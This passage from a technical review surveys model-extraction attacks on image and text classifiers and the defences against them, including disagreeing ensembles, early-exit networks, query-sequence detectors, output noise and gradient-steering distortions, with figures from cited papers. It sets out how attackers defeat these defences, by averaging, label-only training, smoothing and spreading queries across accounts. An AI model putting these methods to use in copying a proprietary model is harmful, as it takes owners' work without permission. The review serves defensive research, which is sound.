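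Realistic queries defeat this kind of defence because a service has to give its customers accurate answers, so it also gives them to an attacker who sends the same kinds of input. Guo and colleagues write that model stealing is "generally inevitable" if those inputs are close enough to the target's training data and the query budget is large enough. EDM relies on the attacker lacking such inputs.

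### Averaging out the disagreement

An attacker who knows about EDM can try to undo the switching. Kariyappa and colleagues tested this by making five altered copies of each image, with random rotations, shifts, and changes of size and colour. Some of the copies reach different models. The attacker averages the scores for the five copies and trains the clone on the original image with that average. The last column of the table gives the results.

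On CIFAR-100, the attack recovered 10 of the 12 percentage points of accuracy that the clone had lost to EDM, and on the flowers dataset it recovered 25 of 40. In both cases the clone ended up about as accurate as a clone of the ordinary ensemble, so averaging removed nearly all the protection that diversity training had added. The MNIST clone regained about half of its lost accuracy. But the clothing clone did not improve, and the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy fell from 68.50% to 63.89%.

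The researchers give two reasons why the attack does not restore the undefended result. A large alteration can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the switching, so the average no longer describes the original image. The hash also sends most altered copies to the same model, so the attacker often averages the wrong set of answers. These reasons do not explain why CIFAR-10 differs from CIFAR-100, since the images are the same size and the hash used the same secret task for both.

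The number of classes may be part of the explanation. Even a perfect average would combine five models trained to contradict one another. If each model puts all its probability on a different class, the average is 0.2 for each of five classes. Five classes can be chosen from ten in only 252 ways, but from 100 in about 75 million ways. The averaged output can therefore still reveal a lot about the image on CIFAR-100. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because MNIST also has ten classes and its clone did recover.

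The attack needs five times as many queries, so 50,000 images require 250,000 queries, which would cost $250 to $500 at $1 to $2 per 1,000. A service could also look for streams of altered copies, which ordinary customers would have little reason to send.

The averaging attacker had to alter the images blindly because the hash was secret. Someone who knew the hash could choose small alterations that reach all five models and get a much better average. They could also keep only one model's answers and train the clone on those, again using about five times the normal number of queries. This second attack would remove the inconsistency between models, but the clone might still be worse than a clone of an undefended model, because each EDM model has learned to give strange answers to unfamiliar images.

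The hash is therefore worth keeping secret, but the experiments trained it on public datasets. An attacker who guessed that it was trained to read house numbers could train a similar one and perhaps predict many of its choices. Kariyappa and colleagues recommend training the hash on private data. Even if the hash stays secret, it does little to stop an attacker who has realistic images, because the five models mostly agree on those images.

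### Training against a simulated attacker

In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose a defence of the same name, meant to avoid assuming that attackers send unfamiliar inputs. They argue that this assumption is becoming unreliable because companies train many models on broad public data that attackers can also get. MISLEADER treats every query alike, running three networks on each input and returning the average of their scores.

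The defender starts with an ordinary trained classifier and distils it into three new networks, which means training them to reproduce its scores as well as the correct labels. Each new network has its own simulated attacker. The training repeats three steps:

1. The defender makes altered versions of the training images by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring them. These stand in for the attacker's queries.
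2. The simulated attacker trains a clone to match the new network's answers on the altered images.
3. The defender adjusts the new network so that it stays close to the original classifier on the real training images but moves away from the clone on the altered ones.

In symbols, the defender looks for the network $d$ that solves

$$\min_d\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_x\,L\bigl(f(x),d(x)\bigr)-\lambda\,\min_s\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,L\bigl(s(x'),d(x')\bigr)\Bigr],$$

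where $f$ is the original classifier, $s$ is the simulated clone, $L$ measures the difference between two answers, $x$ is a training image and $x'$ an altered one. The first term keeps the service accurate. The second rewards the defender when even the best clone fits badly, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

The three networks are a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a DenseNet-121, which are different standard designs. In tests on single defended networks, clones were most accurate when they had the same design as the network they copied. An attacker who faces an average of all three networks cannot match every design with one ordinary clone. Averaging also makes the service slightly more accurate for customers, at 95.46% on CIFAR-10 compared with 94.91% for the original.

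MISLEADER averages the same three networks every time, so its answer to a given input is fixed. There is no switching for an attacker to undo and no hash to keep secret. But this also makes it a single, more complicated classifier, so the earlier argument about fixed classifiers applies. An attacker with realistic images would receive labels that are about 95% correct.

Cheng and colleagues support the design with two theorems, but neither shows that copying must fail. The first limits how far the defender's results on a finite set of images can differ from results on the whole population. The second applies to attackers who generate their own images, and limits how much the clone's error can differ between real and generated inputs. This upper limit rises as the two kinds of input become less alike, which makes a worse clone possible but not certain.

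### One network with several exits

*Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets varied answers from a single network. A deep network processes an image in stages, and the paper's defence, DNF, adds a small classifier after several of those stages. If one of these classifiers gives any class a high enough score, the service immediately returns that classifier's answer. Otherwise the image continues to the next stage. The required score rises from 0.90 at the first added classifier to 0.96 at the fourth.

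The defender leaves the original network unchanged and trains only the exit classifiers. On familiar images, the defender trains the early exits to give low-confidence predictions and the last exit to give high-confidence ones. On unfamiliar images, which the defender generates artificially, the training does the reverse. It also weakens the link between an unfamiliar image's features and its label. The attacker receives confident but uninformative answers from different depths of the network, much as an EDM attacker receives answers from different models.

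The separation is only partial. In one test, 55% of the attacker's images left at the first exit, compared with 5% of familiar images, but another 26% of the attacker's images reached the fourth. Most of the protection came from training on unfamiliar images. Without it, clones of a CIFAR-10 classifier were 78.90% accurate instead of about 53%.

DNF did well against KnockoffNets on a classifier of 200 bird species. With 23,000 queries, the best clone's accuracy fell from 55.49% to 15.32% when the service returned scores, and from 31.29% to 16.01% when it returned only labels. On a 200-class ImageNet task with 10,000 queries, it fell from 73.35% to 56.03% with scores and from 63.57% to 48.95% with only labels.

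DNF also did better than EDM against JBDA. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of JBDA clones from 56.63% to 40.60% when the attacker received scores, and from 49.88% to 44.20% when the attacker received labels.

### When the attacker ignores the scores

Both teams also tested attackers who generate their own images. DFME trains a generator and learns from the target's scores. DFMS-HL, from *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022), needs only labels. Labels do not reveal the target's derivatives, so DFMS-HL uses the clone's derivatives to improve the generator. An extra training term makes the generator more likely to produce images from every class, which raised clone accuracy by about 6 points.

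The attack first trains the generator on computer-drawn shapes or on photographs unrelated to the target's classes. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.59% accuracy, the attack produced a clone with 84.51% accuracy using drawn shapes and one with 92.06% accuracy using photographs from 40 unrelated classes.

The table shows the accuracy of clones with a ResNet-18 design. The undefended and DNF figures are the same in both papers, so Cheng and colleagues probably took them from the earlier one.

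| Defence | CIFAR-10, scores | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-100, scores | CIFAR-100, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% | 58.72% | 72.57% |
| DNF | 53.91% | 76.51% | 18.03% | 52.98% |
| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 15.28% | 55.82% |

MISLEADER lowers the accuracy of CIFAR-10 clones by 47 points when the attacker learns from scores, but by only 14 points when the attacker uses labels. The service's labels have to stay correct for customers, so the training can distort the other scores more than it can change the top class. An attacker who keeps only the top class therefore discards most of the distortion.

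An attacker can run the label-only attack even when the service returns full scores. The relevant clone accuracy for a CIFAR-10 service protected by MISLEADER is therefore closer to 71% than to 41%. For DNF, it is 77% instead of 54%. *D-ADD* makes this objection to defences that add distortion without changing the top label.

EDM does not have this weakness, since its models disagree about labels too. DNF did not show it in the bird test either, where an attacker using labels did almost no better than one using scores. The difference may come from the attack, since KnockoffNets sends photographs chosen in advance, while DFMS-HL uses millions of queries to adjust its images to the target's answers.

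That many queries would be expensive on a commercial service. Cheng and colleagues allowed the score-based attack 20 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 200 million on CIFAR-100, and the label-only attack 8 million and 10 million. At one or two dollars per 1,000 queries, the cheapest attack would cost 8,000 to 16,000 dollars and the most expensive 200,000 to 400,000. Sanyal and colleagues found that their attack worked well with only 1.26 million queries against an undefended target, so a less ambitious attacker could spend less.

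The KnockoffNets attack takes far fewer resources. Cheng and colleagues report that MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of its CIFAR-10 clones from 85.39% to 54.85%, and of its CIFAR-100 clones from 53.04% to 28.76%. The undefended figures and the EDM figures they cite for comparison are identical to those that Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2021. If they come from the older experiments, changes in the set-up could explain part of the difference.

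Cheng and colleagues leave testing MISLEADER against adaptive attackers to future work. Luan and colleagues tested DNF on CIFAR-10 against two attackers who adapted to it. The first trained the clone with DNF's rule about when to be confident, and the second also gave the clone early exits. Their clones were 57.62% and 59.07% accurate, compared with 53.91% for an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. But both attackers imitated the defence instead of trying to remove its effect, and the ordinary label-only attack in the same paper did far better than either.

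An attacker might also use response times to tell which exit produced an answer. Early exits save computing time, which Luan and colleagues count as one of DNF's advantages, so answers from those exits may arrive slightly sooner. An attacker who could detect the difference could discard the early answers and train on the rest. Network delays might hide the difference, and a service could add a short wait to make all responses take equally long.

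### Using disagreement as an alarm

An ensemble can also use disagreement among its members to detect an attack. Thesia and Suthar (2026) proposed this defence in *DiMEx* to counter their own new attack, which replaces the usual untrained generator with Stable Diffusion, a public program that already produces realistic pictures. After 2,000 queries that returned only labels, their clone of a house-number classifier agreed with the target on 52.1% of inputs, compared with 35.6% for a clone made with an untrained generator. Realistic queries also make it harder for a service to recognise an attack by looking for strange images.

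Thesia and Suthar's defence adds several small models to the main one and trains each on part of the training data. It flags a query if too few of the small models choose the same class as the main model. The attack searches for images on which the main model is unsure, and models trained on different data tend to disagree on such images. However, an honest customer's blurred or ambiguous photograph can cause the same disagreement. Thesia and Suthar suggest splitting the data either by class or at random, but if it is split by class, a small model trained without trucks cannot classify a photograph as a truck, even when the main model does.

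On CIFAR-10, this check alone reduced the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 55.4% and lowered accuracy for legitimate users by 0.8 points. Thesia and Suthar do not define "success", so these percentages are not comparable with the clone accuracies above. They say the effect is modest because the queries are realistic, so the small models often agree with the main one.

The defense therefore includes a second check, which looks at queries in sequence. It records the main model's internal features for each image and tests whether the changes from one query to the next keep pointing in the same direction, as they should when an attacker refines an image step by step. This check alone reduced the attack's success rate to 41.2%. The two checks together reduced it to 21.6% and lowered accuracy for legitimate users by 1.4 points.

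Thesia and Suthar expect the direction measure to be near 0 for honest customers. For independent queries it should be about −0.5, because a step out to an image far to one side is usually followed by a step back. This lower value would make a steady drift easier to spot, but an attacker could hide the drift by sending an unrelated picture between every two refined ones, so that the sequence went back and forth like a customer's. That would double the number of queries. Thesia and Suthar did not test an attacker who knew about the defence.

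Any check on sequences also depends on identifying which queries come from the same person. *D-ADD* describes a detector that compares each account's recent queries with the training data, and acknowledges that an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. Because the detector examines at most 64 queries at a time, the paper estimates that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to escape it.

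In another test, an attacker tried to hide unfamiliar queries by mixing 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images into a much larger number of them. The detector held the clone to 27.46% accuracy. But a clone trained on only the 5,000 real images reached 70.48%, so the attacker would have done better without the unfamiliar images.

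## Does random noise on the answers help?

A service with only one model can make its answers inconsistent by adding random noise, which takes much less computation than running an ensemble. The service can alter the confidence scores or sometimes return a wrong label. In the simplest version, it adds independent noise to every answer. This gives little protection, because independent errors cancel out when an attacker combines many answers.

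### Averaging the noise away

Suppose the true score for a class is 0.70 and the service adds noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10, so about two thirds of its answers fall between 0.60 and 0.80. If an attacker sends the same input $r$ times and averages the answers, the standard deviation of the noise in the average is $0.10/\sqrt r$. With 25 repeats it is 0.02, and the average will usually lie between 0.68 and 0.72. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 repeats.

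Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) built an attack on this principle in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*. Their main target is logistic regression, whose weights an attacker can find by solving equations if the scores are exact. The attacker first sends each query twice, tests which standard distribution the noise follows, and computes a 95% confidence interval for the true answer. The attacker then doubles the number of repeats until the intervals are narrow enough, and solves the equations using the averages. In the example above, estimating the score to within ±0.02 takes about 96 repeats, so the doubling would stop at 128.

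Yan and colleagues also propose a defence that estimates how much a user's queries have revealed and adjusts the noise accordingly. Like other defences that track users, it depends on identifying which queries belong to the same attacker.

Averaging leaves one kind of error. Scores cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so the service has to replace negative values with zero and rescale the rest. Clipping means a true score of 0 can only move up, and with this noise it averages 0.04 before rescaling. If the top class in a ten-class answer has a true score of 0.70 and the other nine share the rest equally, the top score averages about 0.58 after clipping and rescaling, however often the attacker repeats the query. But this bias does not change which class is on top, and because the bias follows a fixed rule, an attacker who knows the rule can try to reverse it.

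Attackers often don't need to repeat queries at all, because training a clone averages the noise as well. The cross-entropy that training minimises is linear in the target's scores $y_k$, so for noisy scores its expected value is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k y_k\log\hat y_k=-\sum_k \mathbb{E}[y_k]\,\log\hat y_k .$$

On average, then, noisy answers train the clone towards the same scores as their noise-free mean would. The noise pushes the clone's score too high on one picture of a truck and too low on the next, but these errors largely cancel over thousands of pictures. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* similarly reports that the usual methods for fitting models that return numbers instead of classes tolerate noise without repeated queries. Noise harms the clone more when there are few queries, because a large network trained on few examples can memorise their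 errors.

### What noise did to image clones

Cheng and colleagues used random noise as a baseline when they tested their ensemble defence, MISLEADER. The noise could change the scores by up to 1.0 in L1 distance, half the possible maximum. The targets were ResNet-34 networks, the clones were smaller ResNet-18 networks, and the attackers generated their own images. The table gives the clones' accuracy.

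| What the attacker learns from | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 87.36% | 84.28% | 58.72% | 41.69% |
| Labels only | 84.67% | 84.02% | 72.57% | 72.43% |

With noise, the score-based attacker lost only 3 points on CIFAR-10 but 17 on CIFAR-100. The apparent protection on CIFAR-100 may depend on how this attack works. It estimates the target's derivatives by comparing the answers to almost identical images, and the true differences between those answers are small enough for noise to hide.

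The attacker can get around the noise by ignoring the scores and using only the top label. The label-only clone of the noisy CIFAR-100 service was 72.43% accurate, better than the score-based clone of the same service without noise. Noise hardly affected the label-only attack because it seldom changed the top label, as shown by the small drop in the service's own accuracy (0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100).

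### Giving the same noisy answer every time

If a service always gives the same noisy answer to the same input, an attacker can't remove the noise by averaging repeated queries. The service can store each answer, or compute the noise from the input and a secret key. The 25 repeats in the first example would then all return the same wrong number.

The attacker can respond by averaging the answers to slightly altered copies of the input, as in the adaptive attack on EDM, the ensemble trained to disagree. If the service treats each copy as a new input, it draws new noise for each one, while the true scores barely change. *SoK* (Lukas and colleagues, 2021), a study of watermarks for image classifiers, introduced this attack as Smooth Retraining to defeat DAWN, a scheme that returns false labels for some inputs. If DAWN gives a false label for one image, variations of that image will probably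 get the model's true prediction. The attacker therefore queries several variations of each image, three in the paper's experiments, and trains the clone on the smoothed labels. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calls this the Smoothing Attack and describes it as a way to get past output-perturbing defences in general.

Smoothing is less exact than true repetition because altering the input also changes its true score a little. Three copies reduce noise of 0.10 to about 0.06, and 25 would reduce it to 0.02. But if rotating and cropping a picture lowers its true score from 0.70 to 0.66 on average, the attacker's estimate will settle at 0.66. Small alterations keep this error small, if the service draws independent noise for nearly identical inputs.

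The defender could instead give similar inputs similar noise, as EDM's hash sends similar images to the same model. Smoothing would then no longer remove the noise, but the noise would be part of a fixed classifier, which the clone could learn like any other.

Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, use this kind of shared, stored noise to protect a decision system rather than a classifier. The system predicts costs or click rates for a user, uses these predictions to solve an optimisation problem and returns only the resulting decision, such as which types of video to show. They prove that label-only classification corresponds to the special case in which the system must pick exactly one option.

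This defence acts only when the prediction lies within a small angle of a boundary where a different decision becomes best. The system then chooses at random between the best decision and the neighbouring ones within that angle. It stores the choice and reuses it whenever the same group of candidates comes up, even for a different input. If it draws A for the pair A and B, every input close to the boundary between them, on either side, gets A. Repeating or slightly altering a query therefore produces no new noise, and the attacker sees a boundary that has moved a little towards B.

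In a test with ten input features, three attacks recovered the undefended model almost perfectly with 3,000 queries. When the defence used an angle of 0.0015 radians, the attackers' errors still fell as they sent more queries, but after 3,000 queries the errors were higher than without the defence. That angle is less than a tenth of a degree, so the test is better evidence of how the defence affects precise recovery of the model than of how it affects copying most of the model's decisions. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave attackers who explicitly model the defence to future work.

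### Deliberately wrong labels

Noise on the scores does nothing against an attacker who uses only labels, so a service might return some wrong labels on purpose. Suppose there are two classes, written as +1 and −1, and the service flips a share $r$ of its labels at random. If the true label is $y$, the average answer is

$$(1-r)\,y+r\,(-y)=(1-2r)\,y .$$

Flipping each answer with probability $r$ multiplies the strength of the signal by $1-2r$ but does not change its direction. The number of answers needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its strength, so the attacker needs roughly $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many queries. That is about 2.8 times as many at $r=0.2$ and 25 times as many at $r=0.4$. A 2.8-fold increase is a small benefit for a service that has to give every fifth customer a wrong answer to get it.

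The simplest way to remove the flips is to repeat each query and take the most common label. At $r=0.2$, the majority of five answers is wrong 5.8% of the time, and the majority of eleven 1.2%.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, turns this into a general theorem. Let $\rho$ be the highest probability, over all inputs, that the service returns the wrong label. Suppose some learning method can copy the model with $q$ correctly labelled queries and succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\rho<\tfrac12$, an attacker can copy the defended model equally well, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, using

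$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\;q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. In the proof, the attacker runs the original method but sends each of its $q$ queries $m$ times and keeps the majority label. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance of a wrong majority on any one input to $e^{-m(1-2\rho)^2/8}$. Setting $m=\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\ln\frac q\delta$ makes this chance $\delta/q$. The chance that even one of the $q$ majorities is wrong is then at most $\delta$, which adds to the original method's own chance of failure.

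The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The service draws new, independent noise each time, so storing the answers blocks this proof.
- The chance of a wrong label stays below one half at every input, including those next to the boundary.
- The attacker can send any input and knows what type of model the service uses.
- An efficient learning method exists for that type of model. The researchers leave the analysis of deep networks to future work.

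With more than two classes, the attack can work even when most answers are wrong. If a ten-class service returns the right label 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong label appears about 8% of the time, so the right one is still the most common.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the number of queries needed, and better methods need far fewer. The linear classifier with 64 features took 900 queries to recover without a defence. With 40% of the labels flipped, which is too many errors for any customer to accept, the theorem's formula gives about 2 million queries for a success rate of 98%. A method designed for noisy labels needed 36,546, which would cost $3.65 at the study's assumed price, but it has to know the flip rate in advance.

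Storing the wrong labels would not make the defence work either, because some methods for linear classifiers reach the $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ rate without querying any input twice. They combine labels from many different inputs, as training a clone does.

### Noise only near the boundary

The theorem does not apply to a service that answers almost at random near its decision boundary, because $\rho$ can reach one half there. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019), short for "boundary differentially private layer", takes this approach for two-class models. As with the randomised SVM, the noise is meant to affect attackers who probe the boundary and spare most customers. The method borrows from differential privacy, a family of methods that add controlled noise to answers so that they reveal little about a particular secret.

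BDPL must first decide whether an input is near the boundary, which is hard to compute directly for a neural network. It raises and lowers each feature in turn by a fixed amount $\Delta$, and if any of these changes alters the label, the original input is in the sensitive zone. For an input with $d$ features, this takes up to $2d$ extra runs of the model, which is 226 for the mushroom data in the experiments (113 features) and 6,144 for a small CIFAR colour picture.

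Inside the zone, the service keeps the true label with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and flips it otherwise. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. The formula comes from a guarantee about pairs of queries in the zone. Whatever two answers the attacker sees, the odds that the true labels are the same rather than different must lie between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the value used in the experiments, those odds are almost exactly even. The formula then gives a flip probability of about 0.46, although *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) puts it at 0.48.

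A flip rate of 0.46 is below one half, so repeated queries would expose the true label if the noise were new each time. About 540 repeats would make the majority answer correct 95% of the time. BDPL therefore stores its answers to queries in the zone and returns the same answer when a query is repeated. Without stored answers, BDPL does not withstand the repeated-query attack of Yan and colleagues, according to the survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023).

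Zheng and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot locate the boundary more precisely than the width of the zone, "no matter how many queries". But their guarantee covers only two answers at a time, and an attacker can combine thousands from different inputs. Along a straight line that crosses the boundary of a linear classifier, the labels are all positive at first, then mixed, then all negative. The zone extends equally far on both sides of the boundary, so the boundary lies in the middle of the mixed stretch. An attacker who knows about the defence could search for the two edges of the zone and take the midpoint, without repeating a query.

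Many attackers would not need to go that far. Suppose 5% of customers' inputs fall in the zone. A clone that matches the model everywhere else and guesses inside the zone still agrees with the undefended model on 97.5% of inputs. The service flips the labels of about 2.3% of inputs, so customers lose nearly as much as the attacker does. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* similarly finds that the usefulness of the service and the clone fall together along a 45-degree line. Yan and colleagues add that in BDPL's own experiments, clones came close to 90% agreement with the target when the attacker used many queries.

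### Noise that does not cancel

All these attacks exploit errors that are independent from one answer to the next. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, asked how much better a defender could do with errors that depend on each other. Their theorems concern regression, in which the model returns a number instead of a class. They fix the average squared change to the answers, $U$, and compare how large the attacker's average squared error must be after $n$ queries. They assume that the attacker draws queries at random from the same distribution as customers' queries and that the target function is smooth.

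Their first results are for an attacker who uses nearest neighbours, a method that predicts the output for an input by averaging the answers for the $k$ most similar inputs. With $d$ input features, the attacker's error shrinks at these rates, leaving out constant factors:

| Noise | Attacker's error |
|---|---|
| None | at most $n^{-2/d}$ |
| Independent | $(U/n)^{2/(d+2)}$ |
| The same constant added to every answer | $U$ |

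With two features, the error under independent noise is proportional to $\sqrt{U/n}$, so 100 times as many queries reduce it to a tenth. A constant shift never averages out, because every neighbour's answer contains the same error. Wang and colleagues prove that no defence with the same $U$ can achieve a better rate against this attacker than a constant shift does.

Independent noise is even less effective against polynomial regression, which fits a curve such as a quadratic. The attacker's error typically falls in proportion to $U/n$, so doubling the number of queries halves the error.

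They also consider an attacker who may use any learning method. Under independent noise, and for functions that cannot change faster than a fixed rate, the best attacker's error again falls as $(U/n)^{2/(d+2)}$. Choosing the inputs more cleverly does not improve this rate. The alternative is long-range correlated noise, in which the correlation between two answers fades slowly with the number of queries between them, as $k^{-\gamma}$ for answers $k$ queries apart, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It adds a second term to the attacker's error:

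$$\left(\frac Un\right)^{2/(d+2)}+U\,n^{-\gamma}.$$

With two features and $\gamma=0.2$, the first term falls to a tenth of its size when the attacker sends 100 times as many queries, but the second falls only to two fifths. Repeating a query also helps the attacker less. In the opening example, 25 repeats in a row would reduce noise with this correlation from 0.10 to only about 0.08, instead of 0.02.

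Correlated noise slows the attacker considerably, though the error still eventually goes to zero. A service that answers each query immediately can base the correlation only on the order in which queries arrive. If it receives them all in one batch, it can sort them and give similar inputs similar noise. In the case Wang and colleagues discuss, this slows the attacker further.

These rates are a poor guide to how quickly an image classifier can be copied. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and for inputs of that size the formula for independent noise implies that 100 times as many queries would reduce the error by only 0.3%. Real clones learn far faster because images and the networks that classify them have much more structure than the theory assumes. The comparison between independent and correlated noise is more useful than the rates themselves.

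A defender who knows the attacker's method can do better still. Wang and colleagues designed noise that makes an attacker who uses polynomial regression choose an overly complicated curve. In a simulation with a quadratic target, it was the only defence they tried that made the attacker's error larger than the change to the answers. The defender calculates this noise from the queries to mislead a particular learner, so it is no longer random in any useful sense.

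They applied the idea to a classifier of toxic comments, trained on a dataset of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Without a defence, 1,000 queries produced a clone with 85% accuracy. Randomly shuffling some of the scores, the counterpart of independent noise, hardly hindered the attacker. A defence called Misleading Shift worked much better. It finds the most common class among the queries and raises that class's score in every answer by adding a constant $\delta$ to the score's logarithm before rescaling. The clones then put almost every comment in the same class.

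That result depends on the attacker using the answers without correcting them. With two classes, the shift changes the log-odds of every answer by the same $\delta$. Suppose "normal" is the more common class and $\delta=2$. A comment with a true toxicity score of 0.50 now gets 0.12, so a clone that reproduces the shifted scores will call it normal. The attacker can correct this by lowering the clone's threshold for "toxic" from 0.50 to 0.12, and could find the right threshold by trying several on a small set of hand-labelled comments. Honest customers who keep the usual threshold would miss every toxic comment with a true score between 0.50 and 0.88.

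## Does distortion aimed at the attacker's training help?

Misleading Shift, the defence for the toxic-comment classifier, worked because the defender calculated the change to the scores instead of drawing it at random. Several defences for image classifiers do the same. They limit how far the scores may move, then choose the change within that limit that should most harm a clone trained on the altered scores.

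Distortion can greatly reduce a clone's accuracy if the attacker trains on the altered scores as given. The most damaging of these methods lowered the accuracy of bird-species clones from 71% to 32%, with 50,000 queries and no change to any top label. But it lowered the accuracy of clones of a ten-class model by only 12 percentage points, and an attacker can always ignore the scores and train on the unchanged top labels.

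### How the scores steer the clone's training

Training changes the clone's weights $\theta$ in many small steps. For a single query with target scores $y$ and clone scores $\hat y$, the step is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\hat y_k .$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\hat y_k$ is the direction of weight change that raises the clone's score for class $k$ fastest. The target's scores determine how much each direction contributes to the step. If the service raises the score for "ship" on a picture of a dog, the clone's weights move further in the "ship" direction.

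The defender can therefore influence where each step leads by choosing the altered scores $\tilde y$. These scores must be non-negative and sum to 1, and their L1 distortion must stay below a limit $\varepsilon$. Some methods also keep the top class fixed, so that customers who use only the label notice no difference.

The defender doesn't have the clone, so it cannot compute the clone's directions exactly. Some methods instead use a surrogate, a network of the defender's own that stands in for the clone.

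### Making different scores look alike

The earliest of these defences, Reverse Sigmoid, needs no surrogate. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, looked for a change that would increase the clone's training loss and would also be hard to reverse. Their formula is

$$\tilde y_k=\alpha\Bigl[y_k-\beta\Bigl(s\bigl(\gamma\,s^{-1}(y_k)\bigr)-\tfrac12\Bigr)\Bigr],\qquad s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

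The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the change, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the scores so that they sum to 1. The formula lowers high scores and raises low ones, most strongly for scores near 0 or 1.

With two classes, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.2$, a true top score of 0.90 becomes 0.846, 0.99 becomes 0.883, and 0.999 becomes 0.849. An attacker who receives a score of about 0.85 cannot tell whether the target was fairly sure or almost certain. Each altered score can come from two original scores, so an altered answer with $K$ classes can come from up to $2^K$ original answers.

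Lee and colleagues tested the defence on five image datasets and one dataset of film reviews. To give the attacker realistic data, they set aside part of the original training data and supplied some of it without labels. For all six datasets, they found settings that reduced the clone's performance by at least 20% when the attacker sent 19,200 queries, while the target's own labels stayed almost the same. They had chosen the 20% goal in advance, so the result does not show how much more the defence could reduce the clone's performance.

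Lee and colleagues also report that the defence can force an attacker to use up to 64 times as much data. They wanted to make the scores so misleading that the attacker would do better to discard them and use only the labels. The 64-fold figure compares the data needed with and without the scores. On handwritten digits, an attacker who used an undefended model's scores reached 97% agreement with 300 example images, while one who used only its labels reached 96% with 19,200.

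The formula achieves this by changing the scores a lot. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) compared several defences at equal distortion. When they limited Reverse Sigmoid to an average L1 distortion of 0.5, clones of a CIFAR-10 classifier were wrong on 9.3% of test images, compared with 9.0% without a defence.

### Turning the training step

The researchers who created KnockoffNets later proposed a defence that targets the clone's training step directly. In Maximizing Angular Deviation (MAD), described by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, the defender chooses the scores that turn the step as far as possible from its true direction:

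$$\max_{\tilde y}\left\|\frac{G^\top\tilde y}{\|G^\top\tilde y\|}-\frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|}\right\|^2 .$$

Each row of the matrix $G$ is the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\hat y_k$ for one class $k$ in the surrogate. The true scores produce the step $G^\top y$, and the altered scores produce $G^\top\tilde y$. The formula scales both steps to length 1, so only the angle between them matters. The result is 0 if they point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions.

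This problem has many local optima, so the researchers take a shortcut. They consider $K$ extreme answers, each putting all the probability on one class, and pick the one that turns the step furthest. The service then blends that answer with the true scores, giving it as much weight as the distortion limit allows. A variant called MAD-argmax considers only extreme answers that keep the original class on top. A network with fixed random weights worked best as the surrogate. Orekondy and colleagues suspect this is because a high-loss network gives a clearer signal.

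The experiments tested the defence on six image classifiers against four attacks, allowing each attacker 50,000 queries. The defence reduced clone accuracy by 30 to 53% on handwritten digits and by 13 to 28% on bird species, while the target's accuracy fell by 1 to 2%. Without the defence, KnockoffNets clones were 99.1% accurate on digits and 65.1% on birds.

### Steering every step the same way

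Mazeika and colleagues replaced MAD's shortcut with a method that finds the best possible answer to a slightly different problem. In their method, gradient redirection, the defender chooses a direction $z$ and looks for the scores that push the surrogate furthest along it:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\tilde y^\top Gz .$$

The product $Gz$ has one number for each class, which measures how far raising that class's probability would push the surrogate in the chosen direction. The service solves the problem by moving as much probability as it can from the classes with the lowest numbers to the class with the highest. With an allowance of $\varepsilon$, it can move at most $\varepsilon/2$, because each unit moved counts once where it leaves and once where it arrives.

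The method is also much faster than MAD, which computes a direction for each class separately. Gradient redirection computes the whole list $Gz$ at once, which takes about three extra runs of the surrogate regardless of the number of classes.

An obvious choice for $z$ is the opposite of the true step, which differs from image to image. Two distortions may then push the clone in opposite directions and cancel out, as independent noise does. Mazeika and colleagues got better results by using the same $z$ for every query. They chose a list of ones, which pushes all the clone's weights upwards. This is the main idea of GRAD², their complete defence.

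GRAD² also uses a better surrogate, which the defender trains briefly on the attacker's queries. This made the defence stronger, but it also makes the tests easier for the defender, who receives all the attacker's queries in one batch before answering any of them. A real service has to answer queries as they arrive, without knowing which come from an attacker.

The freedom to choose $z$ might also help an owner identify copies. In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues steered a clone towards giving a particular label to a secret image, so that the owner could later use the image to identify the clone as a copy. They needed full access to the clone during its training to do this.

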